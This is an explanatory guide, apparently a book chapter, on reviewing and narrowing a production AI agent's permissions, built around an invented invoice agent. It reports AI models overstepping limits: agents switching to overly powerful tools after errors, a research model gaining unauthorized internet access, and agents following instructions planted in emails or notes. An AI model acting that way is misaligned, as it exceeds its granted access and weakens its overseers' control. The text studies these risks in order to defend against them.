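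People often know about rare jobs that the logs don't cover. Interviews work best when they go through the year in order. Asking what happens at the end of the month, before an audit or when the tax return is due can remind people of a job they had forgotten, whereas "Does the agent do anything else?" usually gets the answer no. The interviewer should also talk to the people who receive the agent's output, because they may have arranged to use it in ways the owner doesn't know about.

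Every January, a tax accountant writes to the shared mailbox to ask for each supplier's total for the year, and the invoice agent sends back a spreadsheet. The accountant thought a person was sending it. Searching last January's mail would have revealed the request, but reading the agent's configuration would not, because the job isn't in its schedule and its instructions are only to help finance staff.

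Calendars provide a check on people's memories. An agent might do something unusual when the finance team closes its books, taxes are due or contracts come up for renewal. For each such day in the past year, someone can look for signs of the agent's work in any remaining mail, files and reports, which often last longer than the access logs.

Recovery plans cover jobs that may not happen in any given year. An agent might have permission to send payments through a second bank if the main one is unavailable. If such outages happen about once every five years, a full year of logs will contain no record of one roughly four times out of five. The plan for a bank outage should say whether the agent has this role. If it does, a recovery exercise can show whether the permission works and whether staff could make the payments themselves.

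Interviews are biased too, because people tend to defend access they might want one day. The interviewer should ask when someone last relied on the permission and what they received. The record can then show the evidence for each permission, whether a log entry, a document or a named person's account. A permission with no evidence should stay marked as unexplained until the owner has gone through a full year's calendar, because nobody has yet shown that it is unnecessary.

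### Switching an agent off to see who complains

When records and interviews fail, some administrators briefly switch a service off and wait for complaints, which engineers call a scream test. *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how the company used one nearly a decade earlier, before moving its computing to the cloud. Microsoft had no good inventory of its servers and didn't always know who owned them, so engineers turned off relatively inactive ones to see whether anyone objected. About 15% of the company's machines turned out to be unused, far more than the engineers had expected.

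The result shows that the method can clear away a lot of forgotten equipment. Microsoft doesn't say how many servers it switched off and later had to restore, so the error rate is unknown. It now calls the test "crude" and relies on usage data and a review every six months. It also found that some machines were needed only a few days a month or at busy times of year, so a short shutdown could easily miss that they were still in use.

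A trial stop is acceptable when a search has found nobody who depends on the agent and an interruption would do little harm. An agent that posts a daily digest to a channel nobody seems to read is a good candidate. Before the stop, someone should save the agent's state, make sure they can restart it, and post a notice, with a contact's name, where readers would look for the missing output. The stop should last longer than the usual gap between runs, and someone must be available throughout to restart the agent.

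When an agent's job is rare, a lack of complaints during a suspension is weak evidence that the company doesn't need the agent. A one-week suspension has only a 2% chance of including the day of a yearly job, so it would probably not reveal that the agent is needed. Some failures produce no complaints at all. If an agent that checks payments for fraud is off, nobody notices, because a missing warning looks the same as a day without fraud. Complaints can also arrive late or go to the wrong team. An unpaid supplier may wait a month and then ring the buying team, who have never heard of the agent.

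Administrators sometimes apply the same test to a single permission, by removing it and waiting to see what breaks. This works less well with an agent than with a server because, as the experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest, an agent that meets an error may turn to a more powerful tool. If the invoice agent could no longer look up single purchase orders, it might export the whole database every night. Suppliers would still be paid on time, so nobody would complain, but the agent would be using more access than before. Anyone who tries this should therefore read the agent's logs during the test as well as wait for complaints.

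A trial stop of the whole invoice agent would be a mistake. The head of accounts payable already knows that suppliers would go unpaid, so the test would cause harm just to confirm that. It also wouldn't reveal the January export unless the test happened to run in January.

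## Weighing continued access against the cost of stopping

Redesigning the invoice agent's permissions will probably take weeks, and until then the agent has access it doesn't need. Its owner can leave that access alone, restrict the most dangerous part, or stop the agent and have people do the work. The choice depends on how much harm the agent could do in the meantime and how much harm stopping it would do. If an agent is already causing damage, someone should stop it at once, but most agents with excess access appear to be working normally.

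### What sets the blast radius

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access. An agent with a large blast radius may never harm anyone, so the owner also has to estimate the chance of misuse, which here includes attacks, bugs and poor choices by the model.

The most obvious factor is how sensitive the data is. People tend to judge this by the name of the system, which can mislead them. For example, customers paste passwords into support tickets, so a store of tickets can be more sensitive than it sounds.

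Whether anyone can undo the agent's actions often matters more. The company can restore an altered supplier record in minutes, but it may never recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. An administrator can remove a bad patch, but the deleted logs may have been the only evidence of what else the insider did.

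Exposure to untrusted text mainly affects the chance of misuse. Anyone who knows the shared mailbox's address can send instructions to the invoice agent's model. If the agent read only forms filled in by staff, it could do just as much damage, but it would be much harder for a stranger to cause it.

Speed determines how much damage the agent can do before anyone notices. The invoice agent starts at 1 a.m., so if the accounts payable team arrives at 8 a.m., the agent can run for seven hours before they can check its work. Even then, the team's morning list of failed payments won't include a fraudulent payment that succeeded. If the payment system held each night's payments until 9 a.m., staff would have an hour to cancel a bad batch, without any change to the agent's permissions.

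Some permissions are harmless on their own but dangerous together. The invoice agent, for example, can edit suppliers' bank details and pay approved suppliers, so it could change a supplier's account number and then send money to the wrong account. A reviewer who scores each permission separately may rate both as moderate and miss that this combination is the most expensive thing the agent can do.

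### Approvals and chains of agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* offers a way to measure how widely an agent's permissions spread. It arranges a company's systems as a tree, with departments as branches and individual systems as leaves. The distance between actions in two different systems is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both systems, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Each further level that the two systems share divides the distance by four. In the paper's illustrative company, two highly sensitive actions in finance and engineering are 0.219 apart, while two in the same part of finance are only 0.014 apart. The company can then set a limit on the distance between any two actions within one agent's reach.

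The paper calls this distance a blast radius but states that it doesn't measure how severe an action is. This is a serious limitation for the invoice agent, because the formula puts supplier records and payments close together, as both belong to accounts payable, even though access to both makes theft possible. An agent that reads the holiday calendars of finance and engineering would score about nine times higher. The measure can help find agents that span unrelated departments, but it shouldn't be used to decide which agent to stop.

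The paper's rules about approvals are more useful here. One covers an agent that can both approve another agent's access and influence what that agent does. Such an agent could let the other agent into a system and then steer it, so the two together could do something that neither could do alone.

An agent that approves another agent's access needs evidence that the other agent can't influence. Suppose a company has a second agent approve its invoice agent's large payments. If the second agent relies on the invoice agent's summary of each payment, one malicious invoice could mislead both. The second agent therefore needs another source, such as the original purchase order. A person who approves payments from the same summary could be misled in the same way.

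Chains of agents can extend the damage. The cash forecast reads the invoice agent's payment file every morning. If a treasury agent used that forecast to move money between the company's bank accounts, a false payment file could cause a transfer even though the invoice agent has no access to those accounts. Under the paper's method, the treasury agent's permissions would count as part of the invoice agent's reach only if each link in the chain passed a threshold chosen by the company.

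The paper's example is invented, so it can't show how many false alarms this cautious method would raise in a real company. When people find a worrying chain, they may not have to stop the first agent in it. For example, a limit on the treasury agent's transfers would protect the accounts from every agent that feeds the forecast.

### What stopping costs

The cost of missed deadlines depends on when the stop begins and how long it lasts. Many invoices allow several weeks for payment, so the first day without the invoice agent may cost almost nothing, while the thirtieth may bring late fees from dozens of suppliers. Some of the cost may also fall outside accounts payable, for example if an unpaid supplier stops delivering parts and the factory loses production. The owner should separately estimate the cost of stopping for a day, a week and a month.

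People may also have lost the skill to do the work by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, describes how operators who mostly watch a machine lose the practice they need when they have to take over from it. The clerks who once matched invoices may have left, and those who remain may not know that one supplier quotes prices without tax, because that fact is now in the agent's memory.

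The owner can measure this by timing two clerks as they process 20 recent invoices by hand, without issuing payments. If each invoice takes ten minutes, a normal night's 180 invoices would take 30 hours, or about a full working day for four people. Repeating the exercise a few times a year would also keep the clerks in practice and make any later stop easier.

When considering whether to stop an agent, people most easily overlook the loss of a safety check. The invoice agent flags the roughly 4% of invoices that don't match an order, about seven a night. If it is suspended to prevent one kind of fraud, clerks with a backlog may skip that check and pay every invoice, which could allow another kind of fraud.

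An agent whose only job is to look for danger should usually keep running while others stop, unless it is itself the suspected problem. When OpenAI halted a major training run in August 2026, many workloads stayed stopped until the company had moved them to upgraded environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work.

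### Leave, restrict or stop

If the owner leaves the invoice agent alone, it keeps all its access until the redesign is ready. If the owner restricts it, the work continues, but a system outside the model blocks or delays the riskiest actions. An instruction in the prompt doesn't count as a restriction. If the owner stops the agent, somebody suspends it and revokes its access, and staff take over its work.

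Some invented figures show how the three options compare. Suppose that misuse of the invoice agent as it is now would cost $2 million, mostly in payments to false accounts. Requiring a person to approve large payments would reduce the loss to $200,000, provided the payment system also caps the nightly total of smaller payments. Without that cap, an attacker could split a large theft into many small ones. The approvals cost $500 a day in staff time and delays. Stopping the agent costs $6,000 a day, with $1,800 for the clerks' 30 hours and the rest for late fees, lost discounts and extra mistakes.

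If p is the chance of misuse on any one day, the average daily costs are

leave: 2,000,000 × p

restrict: 500 + 200,000 × p

stop: 6,000

| Daily chance of misuse | Leave | Restrict | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (one day in 2,000) | $1,000 | $600 | $6,000 | Restrict |
| 0.0275 (one day in 36) | $55,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | Restrict or stop |
| 0.05 (one day in 20) | $100,000 | $10,500 | $6,000 | Stop |

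Restricting the agent and stopping it cost the same when 500 + 200,000p = 6,000, which gives p = 0.0275. Leaving it alone and restricting it cost the same when p is about 0.00028, or misuse on one day in 3,600. Leaving the agent alone is therefore the cheapest choice only if the owner expects misuse less often than about once in ten years.

Restricting the agent is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of misuse lies between these two break-even points, which differ by a factor of about 100. The owner therefore only needs enough evidence to place the chance within that range. This result depends on the restriction being cheap and cutting the possible loss by nine-tenths. If the payment system can't require approvals, the owner has to choose between leaving the agent's access unchanged and stopping the agent, and stopping is cheaper once the chance of misuse exceeds 0.003.

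The break-even point also depends on the date. If stopping the agent on the last day of the month would cost $20,000, restricting it is cheaper as long as p is below 0.0975. An owner who has decided to stop the agent as a precaution may therefore do better to restrict it now and stop it after the month-end payments. But waiting would be reckless if there are signs that an attack is under way.

### Why the chance is a guess

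Nobody has good data on how often an agent like this one is misused. Surveys of agent incidents count organisations that had any incident, so they are little help in estimating the chance that a particular agent will be misused tonight.

The agent's own history gives a rough upper limit. It has run for at least two years, or about 730 nights, without any known misuse. A common statistical rule says that if an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence:

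3 ÷ 730 ≈ 0.004

This is well below 0.0275, so the record is a reason not to stop the agent. But it is about 15 times the level at which leaving the agent alone becomes the cheapest choice. Its record alone would justify that choice only after about 30 years without misuse.

Even this calculation may understate the risk. Someone may have misused the agent without being noticed, and attackers' methods change, so 730 nights without a detected incident may be a poor guide to the next 60. One new fact can also outweigh that record. If the former employee's password turned up in a list of stolen passwords, the owner could reasonably raise the estimate from 0.0005 to 0.05, which would make stopping the agent, rather than restricting it, the cheapest choice.

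It's best to agree in advance on which events would justify stopping an agent, because people under pressure tend to explain them away. For the invoice agent, these might include a sign-in from an unfamiliar address, a planted instruction in the mailbox, or a change of bank details that the supplier never requested. The owner should also name someone who can stop the agent at night if one of these occurs.

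The people who make the estimates may each exaggerate the cost that would fall on them. The head of accounts payable would have to deal with the unpaid suppliers, and the head of security would have to explain a theft. They can reduce this bias by writing down their figures separately before discussing them.

### How averages hide ruinous losses

At a daily chance of 0.0005, leaving the agent alone costs $1,000 a day on average, but no actual day costs $1,000. Nearly every day costs nothing, and one day might cost $2 million. If the redesign takes 60 days, the chance of at least one such day is

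1 − 0.9995^60 ≈ 3%

The average is the same for a large company, which could survive the loss, and for a company with $1.5 million in the bank, which might not. For the smaller company, avoiding $500 a day in approvals is not nearly worth a 3% chance of bankruptcy.

A better method is to decide first how large a loss the company could bear, reject any option that could exceed it, and then compare the average costs of the rest. If the limit is $500,000, the company can't leave the invoice agent as it is, however unlikely misuse seems. If even a $200,000 loss would be too much, it needs to set a lower cap on unapproved payments or stop the agent entirely.

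Some harms shouldn't be given a price and weighed against the cost of stopping an agent. If an agent can disclose medical records or switch off a safety alarm, a dollar figure for the damage would mostly hide a moral judgment about risks to other people. Those people usually have no say in the decision, which is a reason for the company to be more cautious than it would be if it considered only its own costs.

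### Cancelling the Drift tokens

In August 2025, hundreds of companies faced this choice with very little information. Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, held tokens that gave it access to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. Attackers stole those tokens from Salesloft, the company behind Drift, and used them to copy data from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Krebs on Security (2025). CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected customers at up to 700. The attackers used the tokens directly, so the chatbot's model played no part in the theft.

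Google reported that on 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This cut off every customer's connection at once, whether or not attackers had used it. Restoring the connection was easy: administrators had to authenticate again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*.

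Reconnecting may have been too easy. In its alert that day, Salesloft urged customers to reconnect, but Krebs on Security notes that it didn't tell them anyone had stolen the tokens. Customers who reconnected immediately were estimating their risk without knowing the most important fact.

Workday, a business software company, cut off access more completely. When it learned of the problem on 23 August, it disconnected the app, invalidated Drift's tokens itself and began removing related integrations. It also started checking which of its vendors used Drift.

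That caution proved justified. Salesloft first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But Salesforce Ben's *Salesloft takes Drift offline to build security following hack targeting Salesforce customers* reports that Google later found the attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration. Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's link to Google Workspace. By 28 August, the advice was to treat every Drift integration as potentially compromised, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*.

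On 2 September, Salesloft announced that it would take all of Drift offline. The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025) quotes the company's warning that the chatbot would disappear from customers' websites. While Drift was offline, Salesloft replaced customer and internal credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and limited privileges to the minimum each function needed.

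Without the chatbot, most customers would have lost some sales enquiries. The theft of their records could do far more harm, because nobody could get the records back and some might contain working credentials. Google told affected customers to search their Salesforce data for secrets and revoke any exposed keys. Customers would therefore have done better to keep Drift disconnected from 20 August until Salesloft could explain how the attackers had got in. It is unclear how much theft the mass revocation prevented, since it came two days after the last theft Google had dated.

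### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's pause was more selective. After one of its research models gained limited, unauthorized internet access on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) describes a suspension of almost two weeks, which fits those dates, although OpenAI didn't announce the pause until 25 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably an error.

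The pause covered only internal research. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper. OpenAI thus stopped the work it considered most dangerous without interrupting service to its customers. The newspaper also reported that an automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes of the incident and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI had contained this incident, so the pause was meant to reduce the risk of another.

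OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This is a weak condition, because outsiders can't check a company's confidence. An owner who stops an agent should specify the changes that must happen before it restarts.

Before resuming training, OpenAI barred its frontier models from the live internet during training and gave them a stored copy of the web instead. It also had teams of AI agents test its defences and fixed the flaws they found (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI did not plan to restart the training run involved in the incident, but to start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task.

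The new limit on internet access reduced the models' access without stopping their work, which required web pages but not a live connection. Kitson reports that complete isolation wasn't feasible because some monitoring and testing still required outside connections. Cutting those too would have disabled some of the safeguards that the pause was meant to strengthen.

There is less evidence about how well the changes work. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The reports also don't estimate the cost of the pause, so readers can't use them to judge whether a shorter or narrower pause would have been enough.

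OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Any organisation that expects repeated stops has a reason to make each one less disruptive, for example by keeping staff in practice and writing down which functions must stay on. Otherwise, the disruption from the last stop becomes an argument against the next one, even when the danger is greater.

### When the law requires a stop

Some organisations can't decide by comparing costs. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must suspend its use, however expensive that is, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

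The Act originally applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under those dates, the duty doesn't yet bind most organisations. It probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent anyway, because paying suppliers isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, though ranking job applicants is.

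US federal agencies had an earlier deadline of April 2026. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't comply.

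The memo also allows for cases where stopping a system would do harm. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The second ground is easier to abuse because almost any team can describe its work as critical. Requiring the officer to justify each waiver for a specific system makes abuse harder, but only if the officer is willing to refuse.

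A company not covered by these rules can use the same kind of written finding when it lets a production agent keep excess access. For the invoice agent, the head of accounts payable might write that stopping the agent would cost about $6,000 a day, that large payments now need a person's approval, and that the excess access ends after 60 days. If the redesign isn't ready by then, the department head has to make the case again with current figures.

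## Redesigning a production agent's permissions

If the owner deleted only the permissions that the invoice agent doesn't need, the agent would lose access to the director's mailbox and the export of all purchase orders. It would keep its most dangerous access, because it currently has to pay suppliers and update their bank details. To reduce its permissions further, the owner has to divide the work differently. Ordinary code can do some of it and staff can take back a little, so the agent needs permissions only for the rest.

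The clearest case is suppliers' bank details, which the agent changed 11 times in 90 days. A clerk could make those changes instead, after ringing each supplier on a number the company already has. The company would lose very little automation, and an attacker who took control of the agent could no longer redirect a supplier's payments. The permission to change bank details would not appear in a report on unused permissions, because the agent uses it.

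### Why limits belong outside the model

Every limit in the new design has to sit in a system that the model can't change, such as the payment system, the mail server or a gateway (a program that checks each tool call before it runs). Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that written instructions don't work as limits because only the model interprets them, so text that reaches the model later can override them. In all four OpenClaw-type agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text.

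Models vary widely in how well they resist attacks on their own. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios based on documented failures of real agents. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. When a gateway gave the caller few rights, it blocked every dangerous call from every model.

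As Kodathala points out, a rule against using a tool unsurprisingly stops people from using it. The more useful result is that the outcome no longer depended on the model. This matters for the invoice agent because it always runs on the vendor's newest version. An instruction that works on today's version may fail after the next update, but a limit in the payment system will still apply.

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Kodathala also tested two agent platforms with their built-in tools for commands, files and web access still switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. A team therefore has to disable any tool that can bypass the gateway, and preferably keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. The invoice agent, for example, can contact the payment system directly if the payment key is stored on the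 machine it runs on, but not if only the gateway has the key and adds it to permitted requests.

### A separate identity

The invoice agent needs its own account for mail and purchase orders, and a key to the payment system that no other software uses. The new account removes some excess access because it can't open the mailbox that the director shared with the former employee. With a separate key, the payment log will distinguish invoices from the payroll export, and an administrator will be able to disable the agent without stopping anyone's salary. Once nothing else depends on the former employee's account, the company can close it.

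Copying all the old permissions to the new account gives an administrator better logs and an off switch, but doesn't reduce the damage the agent could do. Kodathala compared three designs on nine cases of agent failure. The full gateway, which verified who had sent an instruction and checked the details of each action, blocked all nine. Rules about the details alone blocked only four, because they couldn't distinguish the owner from an impostor who asked for something the owner was allowed to do. Tokens that proved delegated authority, with no rules about the details, blocked none.

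Kodathala built and tested simplified versions of the rival designs, and such tokens are meant to work alongside a set of rules, so the scores do not fairly rank the products. They do suggest that checking an agent's identity and limiting what it can do stop different attacks. A malicious email reaches the invoice agent during a legitimate run, while the agent is using its own identity, so only limits on what the agent can do will help against it.

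### Reading and writing apart

An agent is especially easy to exploit when it can see private data, read text from strangers, and send information out or change records. Parkinson and colleagues propose a fixed rule that no agent may combine all three in one session. The invoice agent does this every night, since it sees the company's financial records, reads suppliers' emails and releases payments.

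The owner can break this combination by letting the agent read the emails but not act on them. For each invoice, the agent fills in a form with the supplier's number, the purchase order number, the invoice number, the amount and the date. It can add forms to a queue but can't change any other record. A separate process takes the forms from the queue and never reads the emails. The form has no field for passing on an order from an email, such as one to pay a stranger at once. A free-text field for comments would let such orders through if a language model read the comments.

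Giving an agent reading permission for one hour and payment permission for the next isn't enough because, as Parkinson and colleagues note, what the agent reads stays in its context after it loses the reading permission. An agent that read a malicious email at 1 a.m. would still have the text in its context when it received payment permission at 2 a.m. Their rule therefore counts every permission the agent has held since the session began, and a session ends only when the system discards the context. The invoice agent's 64 notes about suppliers carry over from night to night, so an attacker might plant an instruction there too. Someone in accounts payable should check new notes before the agent can use them.

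A form keeps out instructions, but a false amount or a criminal's account number from a forged invoice can still be entered in it. The form should therefore have no field for bank details, so that money can go only to the account in the supplier's record. The process that handles payments should also compare the amount with the purchase order.

### Narrow tools in place of general ones

The invoice agent's purchasing tool can search and export the whole database. A narrower tool would take one order number and return that order. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, found that only 9 of its 35 participants controlled which data an agent could reach and which tools it could call.

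The 544-scenario experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that it would be unwise for the owner to leave both tools in place and expect the agent to choose the narrow one. The 11 models tested used an unnecessarily powerful tool before trying all the narrower ones in between a few per cent of scenarios, for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. After such training, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

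Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. But the problem still occurred in more than a quarter of scenarios, and most companies can't retrain a vendor's model.

An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* added a short note to each tool's description, giving a class such as "administer" and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. It compared this with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, both together, neither, and an irrelevant note about response times. The irrelevant note didn't make any of the eight models less likely to choose an overly powerful tool, so the information about privilege made the difference.

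Often, however, the agent still switched to the powerful tool, only later. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article, and each ordinary tool failed on the first call. Without the notes, the model Qwen3.5-397B tried one ordinary tool before switching to a powerful one, and with the notes it tried all three before switching. It retried the first tool, which then worked, only when it had both the notes and the instruction.

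The results for that model across all 544 scenarios show the same pattern:

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Notes on privilege | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

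This was the largest improvement among the eight models, but the model still used a powerful tool in nearly four out of ten scenarios. The last column shows how much legitimate work was lost, about one task in eighteen. Neither study included an attacker, so they don't show how many attacks better tool choice would prevent.

For the invoice agent, removing the export is simpler and more reliable than discouraging its use. Without the export, the agent can retry a failed lookup after a few minutes and, if the retry also fails, leave the invoice for the next night, so a few suppliers might be paid a day late.

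### Limits on amounts and recipients

A tool that only makes payments can still let an agent pay any amount to anyone. Limiting the values the agent can supply in each call addresses this. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and these values, such as the recipient of a message, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

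In Progent, a language model drafts the rules for each task and may revise them as the agent learns more. Since an attacker might mislead that model as well, a separate program checks whether each revision would allow anything new. Revisions that only tighten the rules take effect automatically, and any that would loosen them need approval.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On another set of tests, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had every request for wider rules approved in these tests. A simpler defence that allowed or blocked whole tools, whatever the recipient or amount, stopped fewer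 attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

In *Bounded Agents* (2026), another team got similar security from Progent with handwritten rules. No attack succeeded in any of the areas tested, and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. The unfinished tasks don't measure how much legitimate work the rules refused, because agents also fail tasks for other reasons.

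The test of Kodathala's gateway was much closer to the invoice agent's job. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. The two models tested made seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked them all. It also refused one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%. None of the attacks had fully succeeded without the gateway either, so on this small test it prevented some useful work without reducing the number of successful attacks, though it would be more valuable with a model that was easier to fool.

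The refused payment points to a better rule for the invoice agent: a payment to a new supplier should wait for a person instead of failing. The payment system could release a payment automatically only if all of these are true:

- The company has paid the supplier before, and the supplier's bank details haven't changed in the past ten days.
- The amount is no more than what remains unpaid on the purchase order.
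- The payment is no larger than $10,000.
- The night's automatic payments come to no more than $200,000 in total.

Anything else goes to a list for staff to review in the morning. The unpaid-balance condition will also catch many accidental double payments. The nightly total is there because a series of calls can do harm even if each one is within the rules, as Kodathala acknowledges. The owner should check these figures against a month of past payments, including the last day of the month, before anyone relies on them.

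### Credentials for one task at a time

The invoice agent's current credentials work at all hours, though it uses them mostly at night. With short-lived credentials, a separate service issues access when a job starts, and the access expires soon after the job is due to finish. Parkinson and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tested, a version in which an agent normally has very little access, temporarily gets more within bounds set by its owner, and then loses it automatically.

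Deciding which permissions each task should get is harder. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could do this from a description of the task. The study used 600 invented office tasks from six departments, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Each permission had a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for its risk, so an agent with all 15 had a total weight of 31. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

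Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total weight. Also limiting it to the permissions predicted for the task removed 84.4%, leaving an average weight of just under 5. This difference supports setting permissions by task rather than by role.

But 23% of the tasks also lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that this figure should be below 10% for a system that blocks work, and no setting achieved that. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, did better at 11%, but it granted unneeded permissions in 42% of tasks, against 23% for the small model. The 84.4% also overstates the system's performance, because it counts every permission removed, including the needed ones, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. All the tasks were legitimate, so the study measured how much work the system would obstruct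 but not how many attacks it would prevent.

Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions. One rule removed web access from any agent that could open uploaded files. When Noyan applied the rule to all of a department's permissions, it blocked 31% of the data analysts' tasks, none of which needed both permissions. Noyan concludes that such rules should take effect only when an agent tries to use the second permission of a forbidden pair.

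The invoice agent's owner already has a list of its jobs, so the scheduler can request the right credential for each one without software to predict the agent's permissions. The nightly credential might work from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. The credential for reading the payment history might work during the same hours on only four nights a year, so that permission would exist for 16 hours a year instead of 8,760.

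Short-lived credentials are most useful against theft, since a token stolen on Monday night no longer works on Tuesday. They don't help against a malicious email that the agent reads at 1:30 a.m., while its credential is valid. They also make the agent depend on the service that issues them. If that service is down at 1 a.m., no payments go out, so someone needs to receive an alert.

### Approval for irreversible actions

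Some of the invoice agent's actions, especially large payments, are hard to undo whatever limits apply. The new design requires a person to approve any payment over $10,000, the first payment to a new supplier, and any payment to a supplier whose bank details recently changed. Forms don't need approval because a clerk can correct mistakes in them at any time before payment.

The usual objection to requiring human approval is that people soon approve everything without looking. Its supporters often quote a 93% approval rate, which Parkinson and colleagues attribute to an unnamed vendor. The source is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, which by default asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. The post states the figure in one sentence and gives no sample size, period or method.

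An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that users were careless, since 93% of the requests may have been harmless. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to show them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

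The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these requests. Even so, the result is much better evidence for the objection than the 93% figure.

One response is to ask for approval less often. If the invoice agent needed approval for each of its roughly 180 nightly payments, the clerks would probably stop reading the requests. Under the new rules they might see seven. The experiment suggests this will help, but not enough, since most testers missed the dangerous command even early on.

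Another response is to ask users to approve a whole plan rather than a single step. In the same post, Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Users evidently read the plans, but they may reject them mostly because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan.

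An approval is also more useful if the approver has to check something. For a large payment, the screen could show the original purchase order beside the invoice, with a field where the clerk enters the amount from the order. Once a month, the company could add a false request to the list and see whether anyone refuses it. The results would give the company its own version of Anthropic's figure. If clerks keep approving the false requests, the company shouldn't count approval as a safeguard when it estimates the blast radius.

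The fixed limits should also apply to actions that a person has approved. If a clerk approves a payment by mistake, it still can't go to an account that isn't in the supplier's record.

### How Anthropic changed Claude Code's permissions

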